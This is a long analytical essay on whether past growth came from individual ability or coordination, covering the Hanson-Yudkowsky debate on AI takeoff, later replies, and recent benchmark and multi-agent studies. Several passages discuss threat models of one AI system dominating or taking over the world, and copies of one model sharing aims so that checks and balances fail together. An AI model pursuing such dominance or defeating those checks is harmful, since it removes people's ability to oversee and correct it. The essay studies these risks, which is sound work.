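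- **Variants have several effects.** The variants that raised these three scores overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes. Selection may have acted on how people used or stored food, and the scores may have risen as a side effect.
- **Ancestry can create false trends.** A simple analysis of height found an overwhelmingly strong trend over time, which disappeared once Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry. They did make this correction for the other scores, but it shows how much depends on getting it right.

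Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter. The finding that selection continued after farming began is solid, since it is also supported by hundreds of individual variants, many of them linked to immunity. It is still unknown whether selection made anyone better at thinking.

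Studies of this kind do not support any conclusion about differences in ability between living groups, because the trend describes one part of the world over time and does not compare it with any other. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) looked for selection in five regions of the world and found that many of the signals were shared.

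Comparing the polygenic scores of living groups would not help either. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, explain that groups can differ genetically yet have the same genetic average for a trait. For example, one helpful variant may be more common in one group and an equally helpful variant more common in the other, so that the two cancel out. Polygenic scores also become less accurate for people genetically distant from those in the original study, and they can pick up differences in environment. Breeders deal with such problems by raising different strains under identical conditions, which would be unethical with people.

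### Smaller brains?

Brain size gives no sign that people were getting cleverer, which might be expected to have made their brains grow. Researchers disagree only about whether brains shrank. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) fitted a line with several bends to data from 981 skulls of humans and their ancestors. They found a sharp decline beginning about 3,000 years ago and suggested that people needed less brainpower once they could rely on knowledge held by others, which would mean that coordination partly replaced individual capacity.

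In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years. When they replaced the individual skulls with one average for each century, the decline in brain size disappeared. The reply, *Human brains have shrunk*, argues that this method gives a century with a single skull as much weight as one with hundreds. After dropping a disputed collection and adding skulls from the critical period, the original team still found that modern brains were about one standard deviation smaller than ice-age brains.

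The reply makes a reasonable case that brains became smaller, but the date is much less certain because few skulls come from the right period. The explanation is even more speculative and relies partly on a comparison with ants. Bodies also became smaller, which accounts for some of the decrease in brain size.

The effect on ability is easy to exaggerate. If the correlation of 0.3 between brain size and intelligence that Yudkowsky cites were entirely causal, brains one standard deviation smaller would lower average ability by 0.3 standard deviations, cancelling the whole gain in the breeder's example. The correlation probably isn't entirely causal, so neither number is very reliable.

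### Food, schooling and a few well-read people

Ability can rise much faster through food and teaching than through genes. Average results on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a pattern known as the Flynn effect. Genes could not have changed enough in so short a time to explain the rise. But psychologists only began using such tests in the early 1900s, so the measured gains came after industrialisation and may well be a result of it.

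Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda argued in *Precocious Albion* (2014) that British workers were better fed and better trained than French workers on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. They pointed to British workers' greater height as a sign of better childhood nutrition, and to apprenticeship as the source of their mechanical skill.

This is probably the strongest version of the individual explanation, because the difference existed at the right time and in the right country. But it doesn't explain how growth began, since English productivity had been growing since about 1600 and some of the extra food must have come from that growth. Individual skill also depended on organisation, because people acquired it through apprenticeship, an institution in which a master agreed to train someone else's child.

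Ordinary literacy is a weaker candidate. Boberg-Fazlic and colleagues found that 68 percent of the fathers in the 1725–1774 group from the English parish registers could sign their names, and 62 percent in the 1775–1824 group. Only about 30 percent of labourers could sign. The later group includes fewer professionals, so literacy may not have fallen, but it shows no sign of a surge.

The knowledge and skill of a small, well-educated group, which economists call upper-tail human capital, may have mattered more than general literacy. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2015) measured it in eighteenth-century France by counting subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work that described crafts and machines in detail. French cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once industrialisation began. Cities with higher general literacy were more developed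 to begin with, but they did not grow faster.

But subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* were not necessarily exceptional thinkers. It was expensive, so the number of subscribers in a city also reflects how many rich and curious people lived there. Above all, it spread knowledge. A merchant who read about a new technique and told a local manufacturer about it added to coordination as much as to individual capacity, and we cannot separate the two by looking at city growth.

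### Are abler people better at cooperating?

Higher ability could also have raised growth indirectly, by making people better at working together. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They split volunteers into higher- and lower-scoring groups using a reasoning test, then had members of each group play games with one another for money.

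The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. Suppose two players earn 4 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. Cheating gains 1 point now but loses 2 points in every later round if the partner stops cooperating. If each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, a player can expect three more rounds on average, so cheating gains 1 point but loses an expected 6. If the chance is only 25 percent, the expected loss is less than 1 point, so the player does better by cheating.

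When the games were likely to continue, the groups with higher intelligence scores learned to cooperate much more often than the others. Intelligence made a large difference mainly when players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. Conscientiousness, which is closer to the habits Clark emphasises, had only a temporary effect. These results support the idea that institutions depend partly on individual ability, since trade and credit often require people to resist a quick profit. They also show that cooperation depends heavily on the rules, because the same people have less reason to cooperate when they are unlikely to meet again. A court or a merchant guild can give them more reason to cooperate without any change in their intelligence.

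Other experiments suggest that groups can differ in ability for reasons that have little to do with their members' intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a variety of tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, but their results were only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of their members. Groups did better when members were good at reading other people's emotions and shared speaking turns more equally.

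Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017) that members' intelligence explained nearly all the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, then pooled data from many earlier studies in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They again found a general group ability, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Since the original team contributed to that analysis, a large replication by independent researchers would be more convincing. The tasks were also short and the groups small, so members had little chance to specialise or learn from one another, which are the main ways coordination would have helped in a workshop or a scientific society.

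## What has the debate over AI takeoff drawn from this history?

Forecasters of AI takeoff have argued over the causes of past growth since at least 2008, when Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated them in a long exchange of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson thought they agreed on a lot, including that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would probably arrive within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single AI program could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

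### Hanson extrapolates

In 2008 Hanson counted four great transitions: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a post from June of that year, he assumes that the next one will resemble them. The change would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to month. He calls this an outside view, a forecast from the statistics of similar cases. He distrusts inside views, in which people imagine how events will unfold and forget how quickly errors build up. During the debate he put the chance that the pattern wouldn't continue at between a quarter and a half.

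Hanson forecast extremely fast growth but doubted that one system would capture most of it, because whoever started each new growth mode seemed to get a smaller lead than the last. The descendants of the first successful form of life left no trace of any other, but Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe by industrialising first.

He suggests three reasons. Fewer generations now pass in each doubling, so a head start has less time to compound. People can also copy a neighbour's innovation, whereas a useful gene couldn't cross from humans to chimpanzees. And trading partners depend on each other, which makes it harder for one to displace the rest.

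The number of generations per doubling has fallen, but that trend could easily reverse, and Hanson concedes that this reason depends on how long a generation lasts. With 25-year generations and the doubling times in his later table, one doubling took 10,000 generations for early humans, 40 for farmers and less than one for industrial societies. If an AI could copy itself in an hour, 720 generations would fit into a month. The other two reasons hold up better, but they assume that AI developers leak or trade what they know. A reader of the post pointed out that a company can keep its AI software on its own servers, where it would be much harder for rivals to copy than a plough or a steam engine.

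Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community. Yudkowsky found the comparison with AI astonishing because he thought a mouse was nothing like a larger prefrontal cortex.

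### Yudkowsky looks for causes

Yudkowsky replied that a trend can fail when its cause changes. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, came from human engineers whose neurons all ran at about the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, he would expect faster progress whatever the trend over the last hundred years, though he doesn't say how much faster. He thinks that when causes change this much, people can draw only rough conclusions, and only when the reasons strongly favor one side.

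Yudkowsky's own account of history is about optimisation, which he defines as finding rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection does this by trial and error, and human brains do it far faster. Progress can speed up because one good design makes others easier to find, but the search process itself has hardly ever changed. Evolution didn't get better at finding designs because it had produced cats, for example, and scientists invented calculus and computers with much the same brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky makes exceptions for sex, which changed how natural selection works, and for writing and science, which changed how people think. An AI that rewrote its own code would be repeatedly improving the search process.

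On this view, small improvements to human intelligence would matter much less than self-improving AI. Yudkowsky guessed that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, might shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years. With self-improving AI, he thought the doubling time could be far shorter than a month.

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson inferred from Yudkowsky's account that the largest accelerations should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. He didn't find that pattern. Growth rates rose by similar factors with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought it implausible that writing caused farming or that scientific thinking alone caused industry. Of the five most dramatic events in the traditional fossil record, he counted perhaps two of the kind Yudkowsky emphasised.

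Yudkowsky admitted that farming hadn't crossed his mind as a major innovation. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, from November 2008, he conceded that it was a watershed, but attributed its importance to what followed. In his account, settled farming led to repeated trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. Surplus food also supported specialists, and he suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject achieves more than a hundred farmers who occasionally think about it. So the debate's main defender of individual intelligence explained the effects of farming almost entirely by coordination. His sequence puts writing after farming, so it avoids Hanson's objection that writing didn't cause farming. It is harder to reconcile with the population record, which shows no large jump in growth after writing appeared.

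Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a change to the searcher would cause the next acceleration if such changes hadn't caused the earlier ones. Yudkowsky answered that output is a poor measure of how fast designs improve. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but needs 10 percent more energy could replace the old kind while the total number of wolves falls, because prey is limited. The point is fair, and a Malthusian economy hides improvements in a similar way. But if growth figures can't count against Yudkowsky's theory, they can't support it either, so he has to rely on his reasoning about self-improving machines.

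According to AI Impacts' later *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson would be influenced by evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates, or by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

### An advantage that comes only once

Yudkowsky later carefully considered the collective explanation of human success in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He wanted to know how much a mind could gain by reinvesting its improvements in further improvement, and he began with the first nuclear reactor as an analogy. Each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, so the reaction kept growing. At 0.9994 it would have died out. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because a few neutrons came out late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same ratio. An AI that had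 to wait for new chip factories would be like the slow reaction, and one that could rewrite its own software would be like the fast one.

Humans have better brains than chimpanzees, but they also far outnumber them and communicate much better. To the extent that population and language explain achievements such as the Moon landing, the human lead over chimpanzees is weaker evidence that better brains bring huge returns.

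Yudkowsky imagines someone objecting that chimpanzees couldn't have used the knowledge anyway, since they would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. On this view, humans needed both intelligence and communication.

Becoming able to accumulate knowledge may be a threshold that a species crosses only once. If crossing it produced most of humans' advantage over other animals, a smarter machine couldn't get the same gain by crossing it again. But humans may have barely crossed it. People pass on their skills slowly and imperfectly, while AIs might copy whole skills to one another.

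The sceptic can answer that the first bit of sharing matters most. Suppose that everyone has one idea, and that the knowledge a society builds up is the number of people multiplied by the share of ideas they pass on:

| Population | Share of ideas passed on | Ideas that accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
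| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

Yudkowsky makes the sceptic's case by comparing populations of different sizes. A thousand people who share a little beat 100 million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly still lose to 100 million who share poorly. The last row weakens that case, because anyone who can make enough copies of the perfect sharers can get a hundredfold gain, and software is easy to copy.

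He also asks why the printing press brought larger gains than speech or writing if the benefits of sharing came all at once. The printing press is weak evidence, because Song China had printed books but no lasting growth, and English productivity began to rise only about 150 years after Gutenberg.

A similar argument about abstraction is that human minds may already be able to grasp anything worth understanding, so a more general mind would gain nothing. Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.

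He is quite willing to believe that humans crossed some thresholds, less willing to believe that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way over one, rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent, and extremely sceptical that no more thresholds lie ahead. Nobody knows how to measure these percentages, so his argument doesn't settle the speed of takeoff. But it does show that a collective explanation of the past need not imply a slow takeoff. If humans gained their advantage by sharing knowledge, machines that share it perfectly might gain a great deal more.

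### What was evolution selecting for?

Hanson had expected AI to begin with emulations, software copies of scanned human brains. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain scanning, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano became the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. He expects a "slow" takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is still fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year.

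The human lead over chimpanzees looks like a counterexample to steady progress, because a modest change in brains had an enormous effect. Christiano replies that natural selection wasn't favouring chimpanzees for making technology or building up a culture, because individuals gain little from passing on knowledge that helps their whole group. Simple changes that natural selection didn't favour might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at culture. AI developers do look for usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects them to find such changes early and usefulness to rise steadily.

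Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, splits this into two claims. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

Ngo doubts the claim about animals partly because culture may be nearly useless until copying is accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill lasts for about 10 learners on average. At 95 percent it lasts for 20, and at 99 percent for 100. Steadily improving brains could make culture valuable quite suddenly, even if natural selection had favored every useful change along the way. Something similar could happen as AIs improve.

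He doubts developers because of their record. Researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook an idea while computing power keeps growing, the idea may have a much bigger effect when somebody finally tries it.

A reader pointed out that Christiano's argument seems to need both claims. If they are independent, then by Ngo's numbers the chance that both are true is only 15 percent. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought that debates over a reply to a reply leave out most of what matters. Another reader offered what seems a better defence of Christiano, that developers don't need to be clever for progress to be steady, as long as they keep measuring usefulness. That works for abilities they already test, but less well for an ability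 nobody has thought to measure, just as someone breeding chimpanzees would not have thought to measure culture.

### Jumps in one technology and jumps in growth

Christiano can also appeal to a survey by AI Impacts, which, as Ngo notes, found that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies. In such a jump, a measure of performance, such as vehicle speed, suddenly moves well ahead of its earlier trend. If these jumps are rare, that is a reason to doubt that AI's abilities will make one.

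How suddenly past technologies improved is much weaker evidence about economic growth than about how suddenly AI's abilities might improve. Atomic bombs were a sudden leap in explosive power, but they didn't visibly change the growth rate of the world economy. Hanson thinks the same is true of computers. The Industrial Revolution did change the growth rate, yet its engines and machines improved over many decades. Growth can therefore accelerate without a jump in any one technology. An AI could also leap ahead on tests of reasoning while growth stayed the same for years, if something else was holding the economy back.

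Ngo questions the comparison with other technologies too. AI developers depend on computing power, which has been getting exponentially cheaper, and they leave most of the detailed design to an automatic training process that they don't fully understand. He would rather compare AI with fields that rely on DNA sequencing, which also became much cheaper.

### Learning that died with the learner

Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributes the human leap to culture. Brains learn throughout life, but before culture nearly everything they learned was lost at death. Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one adjustment in that time. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, cultural change is still about 100,000 times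 as fast as genetic change.

Pope therefore thinks humans leapt ahead because a huge amount of learning had been going to waste, and that this didn't require a sudden improvement in their brains. AI developers waste nothing comparable, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of splitting it among millions of much smaller ones. Pope concludes that forecasters shouldn't use human evolution as evidence about AI at all. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AIs do AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expects the change to be less abrupt than the one culture brought.

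Jan Kulveit, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that animals could already pass on what they learned, since young animals imitate their parents. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. If there was so much to gain from passing on more, it is surprising that animals with these abilities didn't do it. Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread from brain to brain, changed and competed. A small discovery, such as the beginnings of symbolic language, might have set it off. This would make a sudden jump in AI more plausible, although Kulveit's main point is that nobody understands what happened well enough to rule it out.

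Kulveit is right that Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the leap. The archaeology doesn't clearly favour either of them, since elaborate tools appeared at different times in different places, with long gaps. AI also loses more of what it learns than Pope allows. Kulveit's example was GPT-4, which could learn something in one conversation and retain none of it in the next. If millions of copies of an AI each learn on the job, a method for pooling what they learn could produce a smaller version of the same leap.

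### Vinding's forecast of steady growth

Magnus Vinding draws a more conservative forecast from the collective explanation. People's brains have hardly improved in 20,000 years, while their tools and shared culture have changed enormously. He infers that individual mental ability is one of many bottlenecks, along with energy and manufacturing. He therefore considers it most plausible that growth will roughly follow existing trends, even if AI surpasses people in 80, 90 or 100 percent of mental abilities.

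Vinding's main evidence is that growth has slowed while computers have become better than people at more and more tasks. The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. Growth in energy production has also slowed. He argues that growth should have been rising if mental ability were the main bottleneck. He regards each of these trends as weak evidence on its own.

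Even together they don't show much about machines that could replace researchers. Someone still has to decide what a fast computer should multiply, so people could remain the bottleneck until machines can do nearly all the work. Population growth also slowed over the same decades, which lowers economic growth regardless of what computers can do.

Vinding favours a model in which machines take many decades or even centuries to surpass humans in the abilities that matter most for growth. That already looks too slow, because Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading developers think machines are beginning to accelerate their own development. His forecast of steady growth could still be right, but it would then depend entirely on the other bottlenecks.

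### Many minds instead of one

The collective explanation reached a wider scientific audience in 2026, when *Science* published the essay by Evans and colleagues. They claim that each earlier "intelligence explosion" was "the emergence of a new, socially aggregated unit of cognition", not an upgrade to individual brains. Their examples are the larger social groups of more intelligent primates, language, and then writing, law and bureaucracy. They point out that a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the whole system did for the economy.

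These examples don't support such a sweeping claim. Primates in larger groups have larger brains, which is an upgrade to individual brains. Language needed brains that could learn it. Writing and bureaucracy did arrive without any known change in brains, but they brought no detectable jump in growth. Evans and colleagues don't discuss the beginning of farming or the Industrial Revolution, where the case for coordination is easier to test. Their history shows that groups can do things no member understands, but it doesn't show what made economies grow faster.

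Evans and colleagues also cite their own research on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before answering. These models produce something like a debate between different points of view. Evans and colleagues report that strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate, and that it emerged when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers. This is evidence that argument helps reasoning. But the debate takes place inside one model, so the finding is as compatible with a single dominant system as with a society of many systems.

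Evans and colleagues argue that the idea of a single godlike machine leads governments to try to prevent "a technology that may never exist". Evans and colleagues would rather design institutions for billions of interacting people and AI agents. Developers usually make AI behave well by training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The essay compares this to a parent correcting a child, and its authors think it can't scale to billions of agents. Courts work because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they want similar roles for AI. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check the government's.

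Such institutions could be useful whatever caused past growth. But a court relies on the judge and jury being different people. If copies of one model filled every role, they could share the same blind spots or aims, and the checks might fail together. The institutions' designers would also still need to prevent one system from dominating, since that is much of what checks and balances are for. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing over whether the chance of this danger was below 1 percent or above 10 percent, and even the lower figure could justify a lot of caution if the result would be one system taking over the world.

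### Does a collective past mean a collective future?

Even if better coordination caused every past acceleration, the next one might not be collective. People had no way to redesign their brains, so they could speed up growth quickly only by becoming more numerous, better taught or better organised. In the idea production function, doubling everyone's ability has the same effect as doubling how well they work together. Inherited ability barely changed in the past, so we can't use the historical record to predict what would happen if developers could double ability every year.

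The record somewhat supports Hanson's doubts about a lone system. It contains no example of a small team that improved its own tools until it overtook everyone else, and Engelbart's team had about as good a chance as any. But all the teams in the record were human, so Yudkowsky's objection about changed causes applies here too.

A collective takeoff could also concentrate power among very few people. Carl Shulman, a guest in the 2008 debate, imagined a project that scans a few loyal experts and runs millions of copies of them. The copies could specialise and build on each other's work, as members of any society do, but they would start with the same aims and serve the same company or state. Hanson replied that even twins fight, and that firms seeking profit would choose people to copy for their skills and sanity rather than their loyalty. He may be right about copied humans, but developers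 have more control over the goals of an AI system they train, even if that control is far from reliable.

How far one group gets ahead depends largely on how fast its discoveries reach others. Hanson asked why one AI's innovations wouldn't soon spread to other AIs. Yudkowsky thought such trade unlikely, and added that even if it happened it wouldn't help people much, because a human can't install an improved brain algorithm. If improvements did spread quickly through a large and varied society of machines, Yudkowsky could still be right about people, who might benefit as little as chimpanzees did from human language.

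## Do AI systems gain more from stronger models or from organising many of them?

So far, stronger models have brought larger and more reliable gains in ability than organising many of them. Organising many agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code, has greatly improved results on some tasks and made them much worse on others. Historians can't rerun the Industrial Revolution with the same people and different institutions, but AI researchers can run a similar experiment. They can keep one model and change how many copies work together, or keep the arrangement and put in a stronger model.

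### What new models gained

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 to help write it, and one of them recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each problem had to be worthy of a professional mathematician, an advanced postdoc or an extremely gifted graduate student. When Epoch launched the tier that July, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, according to henry's report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

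| Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (revised version) | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (revised version) | 97.6% |

The two middle scores, for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch revised the problems in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain a rise from 38 to 98 percent.

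OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 problems and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch kept secret.

Long computation probably explains part of the rise, because OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting. But it can't explain all recent progress. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that on coding tasks Astra scored 2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol while using a third as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

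The software around a model also affects its performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own set-up, which changes two settings. Both scores came from the same model working alone, so not every gain should be credited to stronger models or to organising many of them.

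Better organisation has also raised mathematics scores. The system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro along several lines of investigation at once, requires reviews of the work and adds tools. It solved 48 percent of Tier 4, compared with 19 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro without the system, although several parallel investigations normally use more computing power than one. By September, even the weakest of the five models with a score in OpenAI's comparison, Claude Opus 5, had reached 73 percent on the revised tier.

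For the hardest problems, developers use strong models and large teams of agents together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) note in *Worse Together* that OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, came from a large number of agents working together. We can't tell from that result whether one agent with the same computing power would have failed. Epoch's newest test, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, may help with such comparisons. It gives AI systems a fixed budget to settle 68 open problems.

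### Arguments inside one model

Some of the gain from newer models may itself be social in a sense. Evans and colleagues describe internal debates in the written working of reasoning models, and *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) supplied the evidence for them.

Kim, Lai and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro count the distinct voices in each reasoning trace, fill in a short personality questionnaire for each voice and assign every word to one of them. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, Gemini identified seven voices. One proposed livelier wording, and another objected when a proposal added something not in the original. Gemini found only one voice in the attempt by DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same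 base.

To check this method, they removed the speakers' names from transcripts of 1,196 human debates. The judge model assigned words to the right person 82 percent of the time when there were two speakers and 69 percent of the time when there were four. So it can tell real people apart fairly well, but this doesn't establish whether a model's reasoning contains separate voices in the same sense.

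They then tested whether the debate improves the answers. In a small model derived from R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They had the model solve number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, where one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

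The experiment shows that this pattern affects accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that debate does. With the pattern strengthened, the model also checked its result against the target about six more times per problem, and solving a number puzzle is mostly checking and trying again. Strengthening other randomly chosen patterns linked to conversation raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening patterns with no such link. If conversation in general were responsible, those patterns should probably have helped more.

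In another experiment, Kim, Lai and colleagues took a small model that had not been trained to reason and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to 58 percent, and it began to question and contradict itself more often, though it was not rewarded for this. A copy that had first studied dialogues reached 38 percent after 40 steps of training, compared with 28 percent for a copy that had studied single-voice solutions to the same problems. The model that had studied neither eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained copy, so for this model the dialogues sped up learning but did not raise the final score. In a second small model, the dialogue-trained copy was still ahead after 150 steps, with 40 percent compared with 18 percent for the single-voice copy.

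Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether a model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. In explaining growth, it makes more sense to count it as individual capacity, because someone who argues both sides of a question before deciding is still using one mind. The voices in a model's reasoning also avoid most of what makes coordination hard, because they share the same knowledge, have no separate interests and have access to everything the others have written. A developer gets the benefit by training one better model, without organising anybody.

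The model may well have learned to argue from records of people arguing, which would make its ability partly a product of human society. But people also learn to reason from others.

### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task (eight models on two of them), with each model working alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents never talked, and the system joined their answers together. Centralised teams had a manager who assigned and checked work, decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams had a manager and some direct contact between members. The single agents and the teams all had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget.

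| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative to the single agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
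| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 percent. A model one standard deviation more capable scored about 13 percentage points higher, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 22. The number of agents had no clear effect of its own.

The financial tasks split naturally into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, then place the materials, then craft the item. Teams divided this work among a researcher, a stock-checker and a crafter, although only the crafter was needed.

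These results fit Becker and Murphy's account of human teams, in which specialisation raises output until coordination costs cancel the gain. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. When the computing budget is fixed, every message between agents leaves less computing power for the task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams of agents building applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams.

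Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. If that holds, each new generation of models leaves fewer tasks where a team helps. But the threshold is uncertain. The statistical relationship behind it is no longer significant once they account for similarities between results from the same task, and decentralised teams gained a little on office tasks even though single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time. Tasks also get harder as models improve, so there may always be many on which a single agent's success rate is below the threshold.

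Equal budgets make this a fair test of organisation, but a company that can afford ten agents will often spend ten times as much as it would on one. A single agent can't always use the extra computing power well, because it works on one thing at a time. The co-mathematician's results suggest that spending more on a team can be worthwhile even when dividing a fixed budget among a team would not be.

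### When nobody looks after the whole

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people who need the same scarce resource. In one simulation, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result.

| | One agent per researcher | One agent serving everyone |
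|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 (stronger model) | 30% | 64% |

Switching to the stronger model at least doubled the result, and so did handing everything to one agent. Doing both raised it about fivefold. This roughly matches the idea production function, in which ability and organisation also multiply each other.

Larger teams did worse, partly because more of their members did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66 percent acted at some point in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. The agents could message each other but rarely agreed on which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent to direct the others helped at every team size.

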